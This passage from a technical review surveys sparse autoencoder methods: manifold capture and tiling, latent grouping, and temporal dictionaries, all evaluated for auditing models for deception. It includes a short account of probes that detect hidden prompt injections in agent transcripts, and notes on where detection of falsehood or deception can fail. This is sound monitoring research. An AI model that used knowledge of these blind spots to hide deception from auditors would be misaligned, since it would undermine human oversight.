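In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday, so two dimensions carried nearly all the information about the day that the model used. In Mistral, the plane found by clustering SAE directions worked nearly as well as the fitted one, with average effects of 2.01 and 2.58 respectively.

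The experiment leaves open whether the model finds the answer by turning around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a later model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into an unrelated addition problem, the model output the expected sum in more than 60% of cases. The model seems to store the day or month on the circle and do the calculation elsewhere.

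### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the sum of fixed directions to curved concepts. In their model, the additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of concept $i$, and $f_i$ turns that position into a vector. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the usual sum of directions with varying strengths.

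They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, reconstructs every point on the manifold.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and latents for different regions rarely fire together.
- In dilution, several latents fire at each point and the set changes gradually along the manifold, but no small group covers all of it.

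Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. A circle of radius 1 shows why training might favour it. Latents can't have negative strengths, so two signed axes take four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. Two of these fire at almost every point and reconstruct it exactly. Alternatively, $n$ latents could point at evenly spaced places on the circle, with only the nearest one active. The average squared error is then

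$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

With the penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ per active latent used in earlier examples, the costs are:

| Arrangement | Latents in the dictionary | Latents active | Squared error | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two signed axes | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Eight local latents | 8 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Twenty-four local latents | 24 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.106 |

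Eight local latents do better than the signed axes whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.05. The sparsity penalty that favours a separate latent for each discrete context also favours one for each part of a curve.

Bhalla and colleagues consider a manifold that fits in $k$ dimensions, where some $k$ directions in the dictionary span those dimensions and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with little error. They prove that an idealised encoder will capture the manifold with about the same error if every pair of directions in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, which fits in two dimensions, the limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be more than about 70° apart. For a manifold in six dimensions, the limit is 1/11, or about 85°.

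Neither arrangement of the circle meets this demanding condition, because neighbouring local latents have a cosine of 0.71 and the two ends of a signed axis have a cosine of −1. The idealised encoder avoids the problem of opposite directions by using negative strengths, which ordinary latents can't have. The theorem also assumes that the right $k$ directions are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't show whether training will find them.

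### Forty-eight artificial manifolds and one language model

To see what SAEs learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions. The manifolds came in eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active, and measured how well a few chosen latents could reconstruct each manifold.

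The score peaked at about four active latents. With fewer, the SAEs shattered the manifolds, and with many more, they diluted them. A peak at four is a little odd, because the eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so capturing four manifolds at once would take about ten active latents. At the peak, the SAEs could not have used a full set of axes for most points, so even the best score may not reflect full capture.

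Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. They tested them on concepts such as temperature, age, colour, dates and the formality of a text. Adding latents to the group chosen for each manifold kept improving the reconstruction even when the group had far more latents than the manifold's embedding dimension, and they conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

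On the years manifold, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that one latent was labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels reasonably describe when the latents fire, but neither suggests that the model represents temperature as a continuous scale.

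Dilution may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. Bhalla and colleagues found that their SAEs' directions matched poorly latent by latent, but the SAEs agreed closely when they compared only the activations on a given manifold. This fits the earlier evidence that unstable latents from different seeds occupy much the same part of activation space.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

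If a manifold is spread over many latents, an auditor needs to find out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms each point up or down and influence one another. The procedure is:

1. Run the SAE on a large sample of text. For each token, record $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not.
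2. Fit the logarithm of the probability of each pattern of active latents as

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\, s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\, J_{ij}\, s_j$$

3. Link latents $i$ and $j$ with a strength of $|J_{ij}|$, and use a standard algorithm to find groups with strong internal links.
4. Keep a group if a few axes account for most of the variation in its latents' strengths, as they should for a low-dimensional manifold.

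The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents once the model has accounted for all the others. For example, if two latents often fire together only because each tends to fire with a third, their coupling should be close to zero.

The sign of the coupling indicates how the dictionary represents the manifold. Latents that capture it together have positive couplings, while latents that shatter it have negative ones because they exclude one another. In dilution, the signs are mixed. The third step ignores the sign, so it can find both the groups that capture a manifold and the groups that shatter it.

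Cosine similarity between dictionary directions is a poorer guide to which latents belong together. The two axes that capture a circle are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero, the same as for two unrelated concepts. If eight local latents cover the circle instead, each has a cosine of 0.71 with its neighbours and −1 with the latent opposite. Engels and colleagues linked each latent to its neighbours, so that a chain of similar directions joined the whole circle. This works when each latent covers a small part of the circle, but it can't join two perpendicular axes.

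Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, but cosine similarity did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, also worked well. The test used only nine latents. Its results support looking at when latents fire, but they don't show that the Ising model is worth the extra effort, which could be large because a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million possible couplings.

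The procedure was also applied to a whole dictionary, where it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had looked for, a scale of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping "possible but unreliable", because many latents respond to several things and obscure the pattern. Their theory predicts clear groups for capture and shattering but not for dilution, and dilution is what they found in real SAEs.

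Mutual exclusion can also occur without a manifold. A latent for French text and one for German text will rarely fire on the same token, and their negative coupling could put them in one group even though no continuous scale connects them. The fourth step should remove some of these groups, but an auditor should still check examples from the middle of any supposed scale.

Outside evidence is discouraging. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report trying similar couplings on SAEs for image models without much success. They also tested two other grouping methods on 128 artificial concepts, half of them curved:

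| Method | Variance recovered, independent concepts | Variance recovered, correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 36% | 36% |
| Groups found by ValuePCA | 60% | 41% |
| Groups found by partial correlation | 65% | 59% |

Grouping latents helped, but it was less accurate when concepts were correlated, since latents for different concepts then fire together. This is worrying for an auditor because deception may well be correlated with role-play in the text used for grouping.

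### When one manifold takes too many latents

Tiling also uses up latents that could have represented other concepts. In their allocation model, Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common concept has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it is given $n$ latents. A large $\alpha$ means that rare concepts are very rare, so finding them reduces the total loss only slightly. A small $\beta$ means that the loss on a manifold falls slowly as tiles are added, so another tile always reduces it further.

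If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary's width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many concepts. A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

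Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. In six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre varied, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, which suggests the SAEs had learned one latent for each direction along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved similarly.

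A likely reason is that a ReLU latent can cover a narrow arc only if its threshold suits one distance from the origin. Suppose a latent fires within 22.5° of its direction on a circle of radius 1, so its threshold is $\cos 22.5° = 0.92$. At radius 2 it fires within 62.5°, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. TopK compares latents with one another instead of with a fixed threshold, so it might keep tiling the circle even when the radius varies, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test this.

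Varying strength seems realistic, since the circles for days and months in GPT-2 vary in radius, and Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. They also looked for crowded directions in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, because thousands of latents on one small manifold would have to point in nearly the same direction, but they found few that did. In one SAE they examined closely, the latents with almost identical neighbours were next to latents that never fired. They conclude that the question is still open for real SAEs, because nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the true shapes of their manifolds.

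A result from a larger model supports the more optimistic view. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, and the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that fits almost entirely in six dimensions. Ten latents cover the curve, each firing over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Dictionaries of three sizes covered it in much the same way, so the larger ones did not keep dividing it more finely. Real dictionaries do tile manifolds, but there is no good evidence yet that tiling crowds out most other concepts.

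### Reading latents together or one at a time

Whether a tiled manifold counts as a success depends on how someone reads the dictionary. The latents preserve the geometry as a group. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone and got a close copy of the curve, with slight kinks where the latents point. They describe the latents and the curve as two valid views of one representation. When they moved the activation to another position on the curve, the model's prediction about the line break changed, so the curve affects the model's behaviour.

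Someone who reads latents one at a time misses much of this. A list of ten labels such as "35 to 55 characters into the line" doesn't show that the labels are in order, that the ranges overlap, or that two latents active at once indicate a count in between. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of piecing these fragments together a "complexity tax". But they first found the fragments with a dictionary, and they say the geometric description is practical mainly when researchers already know which variable to look for.

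The difference also matters for interventions. Suppose a dictionary represents the days of the week with signed axes, and an activation lies halfway between the right and up axes, at 45°. Removing the "right" latent leaves only the "up" latent, so the activation turns by 45°, almost one day, and shrinks by about 30%. With local latents, removing the active one would erase the day. An auditor who removed one latent could get either result from the same model, depending on the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with single latents often works badly.

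One response is to use groups of directions as the basic unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into small blocks of directions. The encoder keeps the few blocks with the largest total strength, and the coordinates inside them can take any value, including negative ones. On artificial manifolds, a single block recovered 93 to 97% of a concept's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

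Blocks could also suit a concept whose direction rotates between contexts. Two vectors 68° apart lie in one plane, so a block of two directions can represent both exactly. The block's total strength would indicate whether the concept is present, and the position within the block would indicate the context. The block would still fire if the concept's direction flipped completely, although the auditor would then have to check the sign.

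This is still speculative for language models, because the real networks that Fel and colleagues tested were image models. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial test, blocks recovered 77% of the variance, whether or not the concepts were correlated. But training often split one manifold between two blocks, and some blocks merged as many as three unrelated straight concepts. If one block held both deception and politeness, its total strength could not be used to detect either one.

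### When context is a position on the surface

It is tempting to describe every context effect this way, with falsehood as a surface and the context as a position on it. The additive mixture of manifolds doesn't imply this. If context has a manifold of its own, the activation is

$$x = f(\text{concept}) + g(\text{context})$$

Context has an additive effect here, and the concept's direction stays fixed however curved $g$ is. Context can rotate the concept only if context is a coordinate of the concept's own manifold, as in $f(\text{concept}, \text{context})$. This description is useful if the context has intermediate values, the concept's vector moves gradually across them, and the points in between are meaningful to the model.

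Even the days of the week may fail the last condition. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on Mistral's circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar but small shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

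When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Days are discrete, so continuous concepts such as temperature or colour might behave differently.

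They also tested context directly by taking short excerpts of web text ending in a day of the week, replacing the day with each of the other six, and comparing the seven activations. Changing the excerpt shifted all seven activations together and mostly preserved their arrangement and orientation. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius before correcting for this shared shift, and by 0.23 afterwards. So for days of the week, the effect of ordinary context is mostly additive. But neighbouring days are only 0.90 of a radius apart, so a shift of 0.65 could still easily activate the wrong latent in a dictionary.

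Line width is a better candidate for a real coordinate. It is a property of the surrounding text with many ordered values, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents it on its own curve. Gurnee and colleagues found three latents that all fire roughly 20 to 45 characters into a line but respond differently to its width. One fires at every width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line. The vector for a given character count may change with line width, or the dictionary may only have combined two separate variables. The two-by-two test could distinguish these explanations.

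When the two contexts are an exam and a role-play, the surface is only an analogy. A smooth curve can join any two vectors, but there is no obvious setting halfway between these two, so the curve predicts nothing that a list of two directions doesn't. Conversation length is more promising because it has intermediate values. An auditor could measure the difference vector between false and true statements after two, four and eight turns, fit a curve, and check whether it predicts the vector after six. If it does, latents that fire at different stages of a conversation may cover different parts of one manifold, and the auditor should interpret them together.

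An auditor who has labelled examples can also fit the curve without a dictionary, as *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) proposes. The method assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the text. If false statements become more common as a conversation goes on, for example, the curve fitted for falsehood will partly reflect the conversation's length.

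## Dictionaries that use the earlier text

In a long conversation, most of the context that could change a concept's direction is in the earlier turns. A standard SAE encodes each token's activation separately, so shuffling the activations would not change how strongly each latent fires on any of them. The model's attention adds information from earlier text to each activation, but the SAE can't separate that information from what is new at the current token. Several research groups have tried to build this distinction into the dictionary.

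### An assumption in the loss

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the usual training loss assumes tokens have nothing to do with one another. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \|x_t - D z_t\|^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big)$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $z_t$ lists the latents' strengths on token $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. In Bayesian terms, minimising this loss means finding the most probable strengths given the activations, and the penalty acts as the negative logarithm of a prior probability. Because the penalties add up over tokens, the prior is a product:

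$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

The prior is a product of one factor per token, so under the prior the latents' strengths on one token are independent of those on any other. The factor is the same for every token, so the expected number of active latents is the same on the thousandth token as on the first.

The L1 penalty does not favour latents that stay active across tokens. For example, in a ten-token sentence about chemistry, one chemistry latent that fires at strength 1 on every token adds $10\lambda$ to the loss, as do ten unrelated latents that each fire once at strength 1.

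Training data can override a prior, however. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a latent of an ordinary SAE fires, later activations stay aligned with its direction for some time. The effect lasts longer in real documents than in text stitched together from unrelated sentences. Standard latents therefore pick up some continuity. The paper also tested a simple way to use it, adding a share of the previous token's latents to each reconstruction, but this removed less than 1% of the remaining error.

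### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues made three measurements on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to show that the independence assumption is wrong. The first was intrinsic dimension, estimated from activations at the same position in many texts. For activations of length 1, the estimate is one divided by the average squared cosine between pairs of activations, so an average of 0.01 gives 100 dimensions. The estimate grew steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens' activations within each text.

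They conclude that later tokens need more concepts to explain them. This doesn't quite follow, because the estimate compares different texts. If every activation contained one concept, chosen at random from 100 perpendicular ones, the estimate would be 100 even though a single latent could explain each token. Texts may simply become more different from one another as they go on.

The second measurement was the similarity between a token's activation and those of the tokens 5 to 20 places earlier. This similarity also changed with position, which is hard to reconcile with a prior that is the same at every position.

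For the third, they approximated each activation with the best-fitting weighted sum of the preceding ones, which explained up to about 80% of its variance. They reported this figure for windows of up to 100 tokens in the 2025 version and for 500 in the conference version, *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026). Chance can't explain it, because 500 random directions would capture only about 22% of the squared length of a vector in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space. But the weights were fitted to the activation itself, so the result shows how much of a token's activation lies in directions already present in the preceding activations. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the activation in advance.

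### Support switching

A token's support is the set of latents active on it. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near some point can vary in $m$ independent directions, and an accurate SAE allows no more than $m$ active latents, then some neighbouring activations must have different supports. They call this support switching.

Suppose activations vary within a plane, and a dictionary has directions every 10° but allows only one active latent. An activation at 44° uses the latent at 40°, and one at 46° uses the latent at 50°. Each reconstruction misses only 0.5% of the squared length. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9994, but their codes have a cosine similarity of 0 because they share no active latent. In a plane like this one, allowing two active latents with perpendicular directions would solve this, since both activations would use the same pair at slightly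 different strengths.

This is the same mechanism as tiling, but here the activation moves because the text continues. An auditor might see a latent labelled "role-play" stop firing in the middle of a scene and another start, even though the model's activation has hardly changed.

The proof shows only that switching happens somewhere. How often it happens depends on how many directions are locally available, and the measurements across texts don't determine that number. The conference version omits the proposition from its section on priors.

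### A predictable part and a novel part

The remedy that Lubana and colleagues propose is Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts that use the same dictionary:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The encoder works in two steps:

1. An attention layer looks back over the earlier activations and combines them into the predictable code $z_{p,t}$. The current activation helps to decide which earlier tokens count most.
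2. The method subtracts $D z_{p,t}$ from the activation and passes what remains to an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder. This gives the novel code, $z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big)$.

The loss is

$$\sum_t \Big( \|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\|^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t}) \Big)$$

The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code, so the independence assumption now covers only what is new on each token, and the full code can be correlated over time.

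Subtracting the context can make a latent fire when an ordinary encoder would leave it off. In the worked example with three directions at 120°, a false statement in French had the activation $2v_1 + 0.8v_2$, and the French direction pushed the falsehood latent below zero. If the earlier tokens were also in French, so that the predictable part is $2v_1$, subtracting it leaves $0.8v_2$. The dot products with the three directions are then −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, so the falsehood latent fires at the correct strength of 0.8.

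The same subtraction can also hide a false statement. If the speaker has been making false statements for several sentences, the predictable part might be $2v_1 + 0.8v_2$, which leaves nothing for the novel latents. An auditor who read only the sparse code would see the first false statement but miss the later ones.

The dictionary $D$ is still fixed, so no entry rotates when context rotates a concept's direction, but the predictable code can reproduce the new direction by mixing many entries.

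Lubana and colleagues trained the method and three standard SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. They also separated the slow changes in the activations along a story from the fast ones, and measured how closely each code's pattern of similarities between tokens matched the two:

| Code | Variance explained, web text | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
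| ReLU SAE | 69% | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 78% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 79% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, both parts | 79% | – | – |
| Predictable part alone | 17% | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part alone | 66% | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The full method reconstructs activations about as well as the best standard SAE, but the comparison favors it because its predictable code can use any number of latents. Luo and colleagues found that it reconstructs activations less accurately than their own method at an equal budget.

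The predictable part accounts for about 80% of the reconstruction's size on web text but explains only 17% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues consider the first figure consistent with their earlier 80%, but that earlier figure was a share of variance. Most of what distinguishes one token from another is still in the novel part, which behaves much like an ordinary SAE.

### Stories and garden paths

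In children's stories, standard SAE codes grouped tokens mainly by word, for example putting every "and" together, while the predictable codes grouped them by event. Lubana and colleagues then had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear breaks between events. In these stories, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. Standard and novel codes showed little of this difference.

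Some of this smoothness comes from the method, because a weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly almost by construction. Tokens in the same event are also closer together in the text, and even a simple moving average would make neighbouring tokens look alike. A stricter test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, within and across events. A version without the novel part showed blurrier events, which is some evidence that the attention layer isn't responsible for the whole effect.

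The second test used garden path sentences, which at first lead readers to a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. Clusters of standard SAE codes matched the misleading reading, while the predictable codes linked the words according to the correct one. Across 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous controls, the similarities between subject, verb and object hardly changed in the predictable code but changed a lot in the others.

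This is weaker evidence than the story test. The model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat". Lubana and colleagues accept this and suggest that the activation represents both readings until the model reaches the object. But a code that smooths over neighbouring words would also show little difference between the two kinds of sentence, even if it didn't represent the grammar.

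They also tried chat transcripts, where the predictable code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's more cleanly than any other code, even though it was trained on data from a model without chat training. This is promising for studying roles, but they used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, mostly a single turn, so the test doesn't cover the long conversations in which factuality flipped.

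### Layouts that come from the prompt

The clearest case of context creating geometry in a model's activations is an experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid, took a random walk between neighbouring squares, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list of words. The prompt never described the grid. After enough steps, the model mostly predicted words next to the current one on the grid. When the researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main axes of variation, the words formed the grid.

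In another version, the words formed a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite by layer 26. This is an interaction because the words' arrangement changed.

Strong existing associations survived when Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two axes still showed the usual weekly circle, and the new ring appeared on the third and fourth. A dictionary with latents for the usual circle might therefore work normally but miss the new order completely.

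The layout seems to matter to the model's predictions. Neighbouring words' activations were closest together shortly before accuracy started to rise quickly, and preliminary interventions on the main axes changed how well the model predicted valid next words. Copying word pairs from earlier in the prompt could not by itself explain the accuracy curve. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs and found both layouts at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. Replacing late-layer activations with those from a prompt for one graph almost fully transferred the preference for that graph. They conclude that the model both infers the structure and copies recent transitions.

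*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) partly explains how the layout forms, through two kinds of convergence. Within a layer, activations for the same word gather into a tight cluster as the prompt grows. From layer to layer, the arrangement of the clusters' centres gets closer to the shape of the graph.

No dictionary trained on ordinary text could have a latent for "next to 'apple' in this grid", because the grid is new in every prompt. At best, a dictionary could have latents that carry the layout but mean something different in each prompt. This is harder to capture than a concept with one direction for each of a few familiar contexts. Context effects have some regularity, though. Hu and colleagues found that how context moved words in one model helped predict how it moved other words in other models.

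Lubana and colleagues repeated the experiment on a three-by-three grid with Gemma 2 2B. The predictable code showed the grid clearly, while the standard SAEs showed it only partly. They then edited the last word's code to match the code for another square. This changed the model's predictions as expected for only four of the nine squares, but it shows that the predictable part contains something the model uses. Such edits did not work with any of the standard SAEs.

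A layout in the activations may also be of limited use to the model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) compares predictions made right after the walk with those made after a few tokens of instructions, and finds that models struggle to apply what they learned.

### When context makes activations more predictable

Methods that subtract a predictable part of each activation should work best where activations follow a regular path. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested when they do by measuring the angle between consecutive steps, where a step is the change in activation from one token to the next. A smaller angle means a straighter path.

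In the middle layers of Gemma 2 27B, ordinary text had straighter paths than shuffled text. On a six-by-six word grid, the paths for new five-word walks became straighter as the prompt grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Across five prompt lengths, average straightness correlated at 0.99 with the model's scores for valid next words. This doesn't show that straighter paths cause better predictions, because both rose with prompt length and the researchers did no interventions.

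A longer prompt also reduced the number of dimensions that each short walk occupied. This is compatible with the growth that Lubana and colleagues reported, because they compared many texts at one position, while Hosseini and colleagues followed one text over seven tokens. Activations can spread out across texts and still follow a simpler path within each one.

The pattern did not hold for questions with worked examples. When the prompt listed countries and their capitals, the paths became steadily straighter with more examples only for the fixed formatting between question and answer, not for the answers, even though the researchers included only correct ones. In a test with riddles, the paths for the answers became less straight. An exam looks more like these tasks than like a story, so a dictionary that works well on narratives may not separate context from content in exam answers.

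### A loss that rewards steady latents

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep an encoder that sees one token at a time and change only the training. (Bhalla also led the work on concept manifolds. To add to the confusion, the conference version of *Priors in Time* renames Temporal Feature Analysis "Temporal SAE". Below, the name refers only to the method of Bhalla and colleagues.)

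A Temporal SAE assigns 20% of its latents to a high-level group, meant for topic and meaning, and the rest to a low-level group, meant for grammar and individual words. The high-level group also serves as the smaller nested dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE. The new part of the loss compares neighbouring tokens. Each training batch contains pairs of neighbouring tokens from $N$ texts. If $z_t^{(i)}$ lists the high-level strengths on token $t$ of text $i$ and $s$ is the cosine, text $i$ adds

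$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and a matching term with the roles of the two tokens swapped. The loss is low when a token's high-level code resembles its neighbour's and differs from those of other texts. With two texts, a cosine of 0.9 within each text and 0.1 between them gives 0.37. If every token had the same code, the result would be 0.69, so the SAE gains nothing by leaving the same latents on all the time.

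Temporal Feature Analysis needs the preceding activations whenever someone runs it, whereas a Temporal SAE needs them only in training. After that, an auditor can use a Temporal SAE like any other SAE. Its loss no longer treats neighbouring tokens as independent, but its encoder still can't separate old information from new.

On Gemma 2 2B, Temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance, the same as Matryoshka SAEs and one percentage point less than BatchTopK. Probes using a few Temporal SAE latents were clearly better at identifying a token's subject area and the question it came from, with little or no loss on parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues joined a passage of Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita, the strongest latents changed at the joins and stayed fairly steady between them.

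In Pythia 160M, choosing each token's neighbour at random from the previous 25 or so tokens raised accuracy at identifying the source question by 0.11 but lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10. That might be acceptable to an auditor looking for a role that lasts a whole conversation, but it would be a poor choice for finding a falsehood that shows up only on the last word of a claim, because the training loss discourages high-level latents that fire on single tokens.

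The split into high-level and low-level latents may also be less reliable than it looks. Bhalla and colleagues reported that high-level latents changed less abruptly than low-level ones in both Gemma and Pythia. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found the same in Gemma but the reverse in Pythia, where high-level latents scored 0.18 and low-level latents 0.11 (lower is smoother). The two groups also didn't clearly differ in how long the signal along their directions lasted.

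### Memory for each latent, or one code for each turn

The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues gives each latent a state that carries over from token to token. The new state is a weighted average of the old state, with weight $\lambda$, and the latent's ordinary sparse activation on the current token, with weight $1 - \lambda$. Training sets a separate $\lambda$ for each latent, and a higher value makes the state fade more slowly. This adds one parameter per latent, about 16,000 in total, while the attention module in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion at the same dictionary size.

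They tested it on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They gave Gemma 2 2B records of agents that had read such text but not carried out the attack, and fitted probes at the end of the hidden instructions. Probes on standard SAE codes detected the injection well there, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens. The slowest 1% of persistent latents kept a clearer signal. Pushing the activation along the directions of these latents also had the largest effect on whether Gemma reported an injection.

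A latent's persistent state can outlast the information in the model, so an auditor should check whether the latent is still firing. But the fading state alone probably doesn't explain the result. The slowest latent among the examples Luo and colleagues list has $\lambda = 0.918$, so its state halves about every eight tokens and almost nothing would remain after 350 tokens. Unless other latents are much slower, the later signal must come mostly from the same latents firing again.

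Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn, which discards token order. In one example, a chatbot reply from a public dataset gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to such puzzles and for confidently stated numerical errors. An ordinary SAE's strongest latents covered digits and arithmetic but did not indicate that the answer was wrong. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often the method catches errors. Averaging also weakens brief signals, so a signal on one token in a 100-token turn keeps only a hundredth of its strength.

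### The cost of adding context

The main drawback of Temporal Feature Analysis is that its predictable code is dense. An auditor of a standard SAE has perhaps 50 active latents to read, but any number can be active in the predictable code. Lubana and colleagues found that the code's attention patterns were close to low-rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of them. They also found that limiting the attention layer's size barely harmed reconstruction. This makes the code mathematically simpler but doesn't provide labels. They showed that standard labelling methods work on the novel latents, but studied the predictable code mainly through plots and similarities.

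The attention layer is also hard to interpret. To explain why the predictable part of a token points towards falsehood, an auditor would have to trace which earlier tokens the layer drew on and why. Even a good explanation might describe only the added layer, because the language model may not combine its earlier activations in the same way. Training can also go wrong. In Llama, the novel part often dominated and the predictable part became useless until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. At a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part's share of the code fell to about 40%.

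A Temporal SAE avoids the dense code and the extra attention layer, but researchers must choose in advance how many latents should be high-level and how far back to look for a neighbour. Both methods also use a statistical property as a proxy for meaning. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a repeated word can be stable over time without being important, and that an important contrast can be predictable. It recommends varying continuity of meaning, repetition of words and new information separately.

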